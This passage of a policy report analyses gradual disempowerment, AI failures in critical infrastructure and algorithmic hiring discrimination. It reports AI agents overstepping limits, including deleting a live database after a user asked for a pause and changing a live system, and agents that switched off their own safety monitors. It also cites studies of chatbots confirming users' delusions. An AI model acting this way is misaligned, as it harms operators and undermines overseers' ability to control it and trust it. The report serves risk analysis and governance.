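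Before AI, closing the schools and hospitals would cost the government more than it saved. By the last stage, closing them would save $57.5 billion a year. The government could afford them more easily than ever, since they would take up 9% of its revenue instead of 27%, but it would need a reason other than money to keep them open, such as voters who insist on it.

Before AI, a month-long general strike that stopped all production would cost this government 8% of a year's revenue. At the last stage, a strike of the same length would cost it only 0.4% if the machines kept running.

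Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while people who pay no tax take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes a similar comparison to the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to serve their people badly. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", since both are high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is a better example of the milder outcome, because its citizens get free healthcare but can't vote out their king.

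The analogy with oil states has limits. Norway has produced oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, as many countries would have before AI replaced their workers. Some of the damage in oil states also comes from swings in the oil price, which have little to do with whether rulers need their citizens. And AI companies, unlike oilfields, might move abroad, so a government that depends on taxing them could end up answering to their owners.

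Norway is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but the comparison with oil states may be too optimistic in one respect. Oil states, including Norway, still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and a heavily automated state might not.

### Would property and votes protect people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, wrote a detailed critique in a forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages could disappear, but points out that people would still own the machines. The income would go to human shareholders, who could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax it. Davidson expects this to concentrate power among a few people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from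 misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so relying on property means relying more on the state. Another commenter, defending the argument, noted that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may not be able to eat. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it.

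David Duvenaud, another of the argument's originators, told the podcast host Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. He also mentioned kings who became figureheads, but the aristocrats are the better precedent for a gradual loss of power. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

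Votes might offer more protection than shares. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers one answer to the worry, which is that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax AI and give the money to those who lost their jobs. Davidson adds that presidents and company chiefs have strong reasons to stay in charge and are few enough to make a deal. One of the originators of the gradual disempowerment argument replied that leaders might prefer a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and leaves their AI in control afterwards.

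These objections are fairly convincing against the claim that *all* of humanity would lose influence. They apply less well to ordinary people, most of whom own too few shares to live on and whose votes count only if officials act on the result. If a few thousand owners kept their influence and eight billion people lost theirs, the outcome would resemble concentration of power, but there would have been no coup to prevent.

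### Could well-behaved AI defend its users?

Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI model that represents their political interests, and thinks leaders with truthful AI advisers would foresee the danger. Handing decisions to AI might even improve them, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and it would be a mistake to refuse good decisions because a machine made them.

One commenter replied that the safest models may perform worse, so competition would push people towards other models. Another wondered why truthful advisers would help when political leaders so often listen to bad ones. Davidson also wrote out the best case for the opposite view, in which companies sell models that flatter their customers and people treat any warning as an attack on their side. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. Much depends on whether people will choose a model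 that tells them things they don't want to hear.

### Would people notice, and could anyone prove the forecast wrong?

A slow problem gives people time to study it, and Davidson concludes that much of the work can wait. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would meanwhile weaken people's ability to correct the problem, for instance by helping governments prevent protests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) includes a similar warning that human control in armed forces could shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people had given up their authority.

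In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that humans would lose influence so smoothly. Such scenarios, Jedlička argues, include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out serious opposition. People who lose their jobs can organise and vote for parties that promise to restrict AI. This is a good reason to expect more setbacks along the way, but Jedlička does not claim that things would end well, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict. Opponents of automation would also have to win, and strikes would give them less leverage than they used to.

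The forecast is also vague. One commenter on Davidson's post called it "indefinite pessimism", meaning that it predicts trouble without specifying what kind. Another compared it to playing a chess master, who will beat you even though you can't predict the moves. That is a fair defence of uncertainty about how we would lose, but unlike chess, the forecast has no clear definition of losing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more sharply, as a state in which surviving people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it. It also concedes that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a value judgement. One person might regret that AI drafts the laws, while another might care only whether the laws are good.

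Prosperity wouldn't refute the forecast, because the milder version of disempowerment would look like an economic boom. The forecast also has no date, so its supporters can always reply that the decline hasn't started yet. But parts of the argument can be tested. If AI did most of a country's office work and workers still received 60% of national income, the economic part would look wrong. If several governments came to rely on AI taxes for most of their revenue and stayed as responsive to their citizens as Norway's, the argument about states would be much weaker.

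### Evidence from chatbots

In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million individual conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, and two others had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

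About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Severe cases of the other two types were even rarer. But at 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

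Some users acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret something don't always return to the chatbot to say so.

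The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose over the year, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the mix of people leaving ratings might have changed. More worryingly, users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Companies that train models to please users could therefore make the models more disempowering, although the one Anthropic reward model the researchers tested neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

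Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested models instead of users in *HumanAgencyBench*. They gave 25 models 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours they thought would help people stay in charge of their own lives. Another model graded the answers, and a score of 100% meant it found none of the listed faults.

| Behaviour | Example of a good answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
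| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a user's odd but harmless priorities | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim the user didn't ask about | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves it to the user whether to quit a job | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner | 33% |

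Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models didn't reliably improve, and on social boundaries Anthropic's scores fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to 13% for Claude 4 Sonnet. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to models in use now. The 468 people who rated 900 of the answers often disagreed with one another, which suggests that people differ on what helps them stay in charge.

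Neither study tests the claim about society as a whole. People could lose their jobs, their votes and a government that needs their taxes without ever using a chatbot, and someone who lets Claude write all his love letters could still have all three. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual use could be linked to such losses, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their results do suggest that some people will welcome advice that weakens their own judgement, which supports one part of the argument. They also give some reason to doubt that the market will supply the truthful advisers Davidson hopes for.

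### Harm without an incident or a culprit

Suppose twenty developers each supply a twentieth of the AI that replaces a country's workers. If one of them withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other nineteen. Each developer could then truthfully report that its model's marginal risk is close to zero, even though the twenty models together cause all the harm.

Disempowerment might also produce no incident to report. Even if it passes the test of being fast or irreversible because nobody could undo it, it may not happen on any particular day. Company safety frameworks compare a model's abilities with a threshold, but the danger here depends on how widely people use the model. The same model could be harmless when it does 1% of officials' work and dangerous when it does 90%, and a test before release can't show which will happen.

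Other cumulative harms, such as the wrongful benefit denials that California's law leaves out, raise the same difficulty. Air pollution is cumulative too, since no single car makes a city's air dangerous, but governments regulate it by measuring the air, setting a limit for the whole city and working back to rules for each vehicle. This approach requires a measure of the total and a public body responsible for it, and the standard list provides neither for gradual disempowerment.

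Developers could instead widen the existing category of loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes cases where companies and armies become so dependent on automation that people can no longer meaningfully direct it. If a city's hospitals, power supply and payments all ran on AI, its officials might technically be able to switch the models off but never dare to. A broader definition would stop a developer from treating that off switch as proof of control. But the developer still couldn't find out how dependent the city was by testing its model.

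### What listing could require

Someone would first have to measure the total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and how complex laws have become. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, recommends adding interviews and other social research because such figures can be hard to interpret. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost influence, or they may simply be getting more done.

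*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring who can settle a decision. In a committee of nine people where any five can pass a motion, there are 126 possible groups of five. If AI models take over four of the seats, people still hold a majority, but only one of those groups is entirely human. Unless all five people agree, they need the vote of at least one model to pass a motion.

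A count of votes can miss other kinds of influence. Moon and Boudreaux also warn about AI that chooses which options reach the committee. Their formal end state, in which one small group can decide everything, would also fit a human dictator, so a monitor would have to check who was in the group.

They recommend that governments consider setting a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. A badly designed minimum would achieve little. An official who must approve 1,000 automated benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Davidson's warning applies too, since people may make worse decisions than the AI would.

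It may be more useful to check whether people could take over from AI again. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations assess this and keep the expertise they would need. A tax office could run one region without AI for a month each year, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. If the staff could no longer do the work, the government would know that it could not go back to working without AI, at least in that office.

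Governments would have to take on most of these duties, because no developer can see a whole economy or decide who sits on a public committee. They could also tax AI profits and give each citizen a stake that pays a regular income. Davidson suggests letting people spend only the returns, so they wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because limits cost money, give companies a reason to evade them, and work poorly if other countries don't adopt them too. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

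Developers can still contribute data that only they have. Anthropic's researchers have shown that a company can study more than a million conversations without publishing anyone's private messages. The EU could require every large developer to publish such a study each year using common definitions, along with figures on how often its models act without a person's approval. These reports would give governments some of the data they need to measure gradual disempowerment overall, though a release threshold for it would make little sense.

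## Can an AI accident in critical infrastructure be a catastrophe without an attacker?

Gradual disempowerment would take years, but an AI failure in critical infrastructure could harm people within hours. An AI system that helps run a power grid, waterworks, payment network, railway or hospital might fail because it makes a mistake, because someone set it up wrongly, or because it interacts with other software in a way nobody foresaw. Such a failure involves no attacker and no AI that resists being switched off. Ordinary software has already helped cause a blackout that killed dozens of people, though AI failures have so far been much smaller.

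### Neither an attack nor a loss of control

Suppose a model that balances a regional power grid misjudges demand in a heatwave and causes a blackout by disconnecting the wrong lines. The blackout isn't a cyberattack, because there is no attacker. It isn't a loss of control in the EU Code's sense either, since the operators could have shut the model down at any moment but found out too late that they needed to. The state laws wouldn't count it as a catastrophe, because they don't include mistakes among the routes to harm they list.

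Some other classifications include such accidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, has a category called "Critical System Risks" for instability in infrastructure, public services and important decisions when the AI embedded in them makes errors, fails in operation or is attacked. Qiao and colleagues consider this one of the three most pressing areas of risk today, along with criminal misuse and false information. But they keep it separate from "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which in their scheme mostly concern uncontrollable models and dangerous capabilities.

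### Three failures of ordinary software

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new trading software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Old code on that server kept sending orders to stock exchanges, and because nobody had to approve them, Knight traded hundreds of millions of shares it didn't want. Its engineers made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. An AI system that operates valves or circuit breakers without human approval could likewise do damage before anyone understood what was happening.

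The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 developed slowly enough that people could have stopped it if they had known about it. A bug disabled the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators didn't realise that the alarms had failed. Over the next two hours, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut down. The remaining lines then overloaded, and the failure spread across eight states and Ontario. If operators rely on an AI model to monitor the grid, a fault in the model could hide a problem in the same way.

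Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (*Load-Bearing*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) expect AI to replace some of the people who run infrastructure, which would leave fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They also point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the models a utility relied on to restart its grid.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of machines had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks with little else in common had outages on the same morning because they had bought the same product.

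| Failure | How long it lasted | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | About $460 million lost; the company soon merged with a rival |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Up to four days in parts of the US | 50 million people without power; $4 billion to $10 billion of losses in the US; about 90 extra deaths in New York City |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to days, depending on the customer | 8.5 million computers crashed; about $5.4 billion of losses at large US companies |

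The official US-Canadian investigation reported the range of losses for the blackout, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated the deaths. The insurer Parametrix estimated the CrowdStrike losses. All three failures began with ordinary mistakes by people doing their jobs.

### Ten operators and one model

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a fault that disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion, and even then they would probably fail on different days. If all ten run the same AI model and every failure comes from that model, the chance that they all fail together is 1% a year.

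The middle column below shows a milder case, in which the shared model accounts for only a tenth of each company's failures.

| | Independent | One-tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company failures per century, on average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in a year | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

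Sharing a model makes failures rarer but much larger, and the average stays the same. A small amount of sharing is enough to turn a national blackout from a practical impossibility into something a government should plan for.

A shared model could still be worth having if it were more reliable. Suppose it cut each company's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The ten companies would then average one failure per century in total instead of ten, but they would all fail together, about once in 1,000 years. The country would be worse off only if a joint failure did more than 100 times as much damage as a single one. That is possible, because electricity companies help one another recover. Neighbours can send power and repair crews after a local blackout, but after a national one, engineers have to restart the power stations without outside electricity, and every company needs the same crews. No company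 has much reason to do this calculation, though, since each sees only its own risk fall by 90%.

Companies that use the same model won't always fail together, because they give it different data and instructions, and some have better safeguards. A joint failure is most likely when the supplier suddenly changes the model for everybody, or when unusual weather causes errors in every copy at once.

### Would enough people die?

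The 2003 blackout killed enough people to pass the 50-death threshold in the state laws, but far fewer than the 1,000 in the British definition or the thousands in OpenAI's. A longer outage in worse weather could kill many more. In February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and power stations in Texas, and millions of homes lost electricity, many for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid's operator later said the system had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Frozen equipment caused that emergency, but a faulty controller could have made it far worse.

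The number of deaths also depends on whether the system can be stopped safely. Knight could have stopped trading, and air traffic controllers can keep planes on the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so for more than four hours on 13 November 2026 after its communications network failed. It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that it delayed more than 10,000 flights, but a delayed passenger is in no danger. Power grids in a freezing winter and ventilators can't be stopped safely.

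An AI accident could therefore be a catastrophe even by the stricter definitions, if it caused a long failure of something people can't safely do without. This is a judgement about whether such an accident is possible, not how likely it is.

### What AI has done in live systems

Most of the documented failures involve coding agents, which are models that write and run software on their own, and the damage was mostly to company data. Qiao and colleagues report that in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then hurried to separate customers' live databases from their development databases. In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

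Amazon had a similar problem in its own cloud business. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, its engineers let an agent called Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records its reply that the event was extremely limited and was caused by user error and badly configured access controls. The affected service was a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region of mainland China, so few people outside accounts departments would have noticed.

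Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial reason to count generously. But if a few of those agents had been working on hospital records or a water company's pumps, the same mistakes might have hurt people.

The evidence so far mostly points to causes other than AI for the series of large system failures in November 2026, although many people suspected AI. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its global email outage of 12 November to a Windows defect that had no effect until planned maintenance, diverted traffic and a busy hour coincided. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the company's tests missed the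 defect because they focused on less powerful machines. The faulty software had run worldwide for over three months without trouble. An AI controller could likewise pass its tests, work well for months and then fail under untested conditions.

The ground stop the next day looked more suspicious, because the FAA had extended an $875 million AI tool called SMART to all its control centres three days earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied any connection and blamed overloaded switches in a contractor-managed network. But *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said his department was still investigating whether SMART had contributed. The contractor, L3Harris, had been updating old equipment (NPR, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026),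 which explains the failure well enough without AI.

It is hard to say how much control AI has over infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues believe that it is becoming essential to American energy, transport and communications. But AT&T and T-Mobile still keep engineers involved as they give AI more work in running their networks, and AT&T's chief technology officer thinks full autonomy is years away, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026). Surveys of AI adoption don't settle the question, because they count a water company that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that lets it open valves.

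### Malfunction or something else?

Some of the other November outages were indirectly connected with AI. Models have become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations are rushing to fix these before attackers can use them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched repairs to failures at several banks and the National Security Agency. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive gave much the same explanation for the banks' problems. The bank had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model alone had exposed.

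These outages were accidents during a rushed defence, and no AI model was known to be running the systems that failed, so the title of Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) is misleading. But the outages resemble the case of the ten electricity companies, because many organisations had to install fixes at about the same time after AI exposed serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many of the world's websites. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that closing a cracked bridge is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. Developers could reduce the disruption by revealing flaws at a pace people can handle, and the cyberattack entry already gives them a reason to consider this.

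AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that some of its agents had switched off the software that monitored them. This case is harder to classify because whether it was a malfunction depends on why the agents did it.

An agent that switches off its monitor because it mistook a routine instruction for permission has malfunctioned, but one that does so knowing people want the monitoring is much closer to loss of control. OpenAI could test which of these happened by putting the agent back in the same situation with an explicit order to leave the monitor alone. If the agent found another way around the monitor, a misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

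A utility can't wait for the result of such a test. If an agent switches off the alarms in a control room, the operators are as blind as FirstEnergy's were, whatever the agent's reasons. An entry on the standard list for any AI failure that disables a critical system or its safeguards would apply without anyone first having to establish a motive.

### Do safety regulators already cover it?

Unlike coups, infrastructure accidents already have regulators. After the 2003 blackout, Congress passed a law making reliability standards for the power grid mandatory, and utilities that break them can face large fines. A utility can't escape those standards by handing the work to a model. Its regulator also knows far more about substations than an AI developer does. This is a good reason to leave failures at a single operator to the sector.

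Sector rules don't prevent every accident. A federal rule requiring brokers to control their automated orders had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital failed, and regulators later fined the company $12 million for breaking it. The rules can also fall behind the technology. American banking agencies spent much of 2026 excluding AI agents from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

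The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, keep logs, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

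The entry's scope is open to dispute. The Act's definition of a safety component covers anything whose failure endangers people or property, which would surely include a model that balances a grid. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect the system and are "not necessary" for it to function. A pressure monitor at a waterworks fits that description, but a model that runs the pumps might not. The entry doesn't include air traffic or payments, although other European rules cover them.

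The company that supplies the underlying model has fewer duties. If a software firm builds a grid controller on a general-purpose model and sells it to utilities, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system. The model's developer has to give the firm documentation and reasonable help, but it doesn't have to check whether the model is reliable in a control room. The EU Code applies to models, not the systems built on them, though it recognises that an assessment should cover the software that a model may foreseeably become part of, within reason. The Code therefore allows a full assessment of infrastructure accidents but doesn't require one.

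Developers can also pass the responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. That is sensible, but reviewers need to know what they are approving. The software executive Amit Shah told Forlini that the person approving a security patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Someone approving a model's instructions to a power grid could also be unable to see which systems they affect.

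Sector rules leave their largest gap in common-cause failure. An electricity regulator could notice that ten utilities use the same model, but it has no reason to check whether hospitals and banks use it too. European financial regulators have partly solved this, since they can directly oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. Their first list of such suppliers, in November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

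Listing infrastructure accidents could put a similar duty on developers, who can see better than any one utility how widely customers use their models. A developer can't prove that its model is safe in every control room, but it could count how many operators in each sector depend on the model, send updates to a few of them first, and keep the previous version running in case something goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted staged updates for this kind of file only after its failure. The developer could also require operators to practise working without the model. Pendleton and colleagues argue for building in such measures now, because adding them after AI is in place will cost far more. Utilities that connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s still struggle with the resulting security problems.

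A threshold for this risk could be based on how many people would lose an essential service if the model failed. A developer could roughly estimate this number from its customer list, but the estimate would leave out operators who run a downloaded open model on their own computers and those who don't know that a product they bought from another company uses the model.

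## Does large-scale discrimination count as a catastrophic risk?

If a few AI models screen most of a country's job applicants, borrowers, tenants and benefit claimants, one bias can exclude the same people wherever they apply, even if the models never break down. Discrimination here means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age, whether or not anybody intends it. There is much better evidence for it than for AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment, but the harm is less clearly catastrophic.

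### One screener for everybody

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes increasingly common monocultures in healthcare, lending and criminal justice too.

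Suppose a million people from an ethnic minority each apply for ten jobs, and screening software passes 48% of their applications but 50% of everyone else's. Economists found a gap of about this size between callbacks for Black and white applicants when they sent fictitious applications to big American companies.

| Members of the minority | Ten independent screeners | One shared screener |
|---|---|---|
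| Passes lost to bias | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People who would fail all ten times without the bias | 977 | 500,000 |
| People who fail all ten times with the bias | 1,446 | 520,000 |
| Extra people shut out by the bias | 469 | 20,000 |

The group loses 200,000 passes to the bias whether the screeners are independent or shared. When they are independent, the losses are spread out, so most people who lose one chance still have others. With a shared screener, all the losses fall on 20,000 people who fail everywhere.

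A bias of this size would probably not attract an investigation, because the disadvantaged group's pass rate is 96% of the most successful group's. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring test deserves scrutiny if that figure is below 80%.

The example is extreme because real employers don't all give an applicant the same answer. If every employer rejected the same half of applicants, many would run short of staff and lower their standards.

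### What happened to three million applicants

Research on monoculture began with theory. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled firms that could either judge candidates themselves or buy a more accurate ranking that other firms also used. They showed that firms could make worse hires overall if they all bought the ranking. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) added the hypothesis that algorithms with shared components, such as training data, would be more likely to fail the same people.

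Bommasani and colleagues tested this with the records of pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. The records covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to consider those further.

The combined results satisfied the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%. But under American guidelines the rule applies to each job separately, and the models breached it for Black applicants in about one position in ten. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in the positions where the rule was breached, almost 41,000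 more applications would have gone through.

The same people were also rejected repeatedly, more often than chance would explain. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. By contrast, in the earlier experiment with fictitious applications, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

However, when Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the company's models score a random sample of applicants, even the least successful applicant passed 52 models. The researchers also had no independent measure of ability, so some people may have failed repeatedly because they were poor candidates. The study is strong evidence that a shared vendor can make rejections overlap, but it doesn't show that a whole group lost access to work.

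### Language models and older applicants

The pymetrics models were not language models. Early research on hiring by language models gave contradictory results. In 2024, for example, some researchers found bias against women and others found the reverse.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten more recent open models from ten developers. Each model chose between two invented candidates for graduate jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers kept one candidate's qualifications the same but changed the name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

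The exclusion rate was 5.6% for "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the finished versions, which developers train further to follow instructions. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the finished models also treated older people worse, with an exclusion rate of 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

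Most of the models slightly favoured Black and female candidates, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the worst bias. The study shows that models from competing companies can share a bias. But it used short lists of traits instead of full CVs, and its models were far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so it doesn't measure how large the bias is in the products employers now buy.

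### When the state is the only decider

The worst documented harm has come from governments. A rejected applicant can try another employer, but a benefit claimant has nowhere else to go.

| Case | People affected | What the software did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, about 2005–2019 | About 26,000 parents in early official estimates; many more since | From 2013, scored applications for risk, partly by nationality | The government resigned in January 2021 and compensated families |
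| Australia's "robodebt", 2015–2019 | More than 400,000 | Calculated debts by averaging yearly income | A class action settlement in 2020 and a royal commission in 2023 |
| Michigan unemployment benefits, 2013–2015 | About 40,000 | Accused claimants of fraud, often with no human review | Refunds, then a $20 million settlement in 2022 |

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and often told them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and the authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though it is hard to know how often the debts were the reason. A self-learning model chose which applications officials should check, and lacking Dutch nationality raised a parent's risk score. Officials got no explanation of why the model had flagged someone.

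But the model only influenced whom officials checked. Families were ruined because a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay the whole allowance, a rule the courts upheld until 2019. Officials had also pursued all the customers of certain childcare agencies without using the model. The scandal shows that an algorithm can direct a harsh policy at a minority, but it is weaker evidence that an algorithm could do as much damage under a milder policy.

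Robodebt was not discrimination in the usual sense, and its software did only simple arithmetic. It spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, so a person who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits appeared to have been earning while on benefits. None of the three cases involved a general-purpose model. A language model that handled claims could make similar mistakes on the same scale, and its reasoning would be harder to check than Robodebt's arithmetic.

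### Would the same number of people lose out anyway?

Manish Raghavan, who helped start the debate about monoculture, now thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A firm whose favourite candidate is taken will hire the next one on its list.

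Sharing an algorithm can still change which ten people miss out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias would exclude a whole group, whereas a mixture of algorithms might not. But they show that a group could be safer under a shared algorithm known to have no such bias. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of hiring that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare could stay the same even if older workers lost jobs to younger ones.

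Hedden and Raghavan's argument works well when the number of jobs is fixed, but not for disability benefits, because when a model wrongly rejects one claim, the money doesn't go to another claimant. Lenders can also respond to a pessimistic model by lending less in total. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same ten people miss out every year, which is more likely if the algorithm stays the same.

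### The dispute over the EU Code

Earlier drafts of the EU Code required developers to assess discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to an optional list. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) blamed the change on corporate pressure. The drafters wrote that other laws "better addressed" such risks. They also read the AI Act as requiring systemic risks to be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

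The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) criticised the first draft for neglecting evidence of present harm in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). It answered the drafters' new arguments in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The table sets out CDT's case that the other laws leave gaps.

| Law | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
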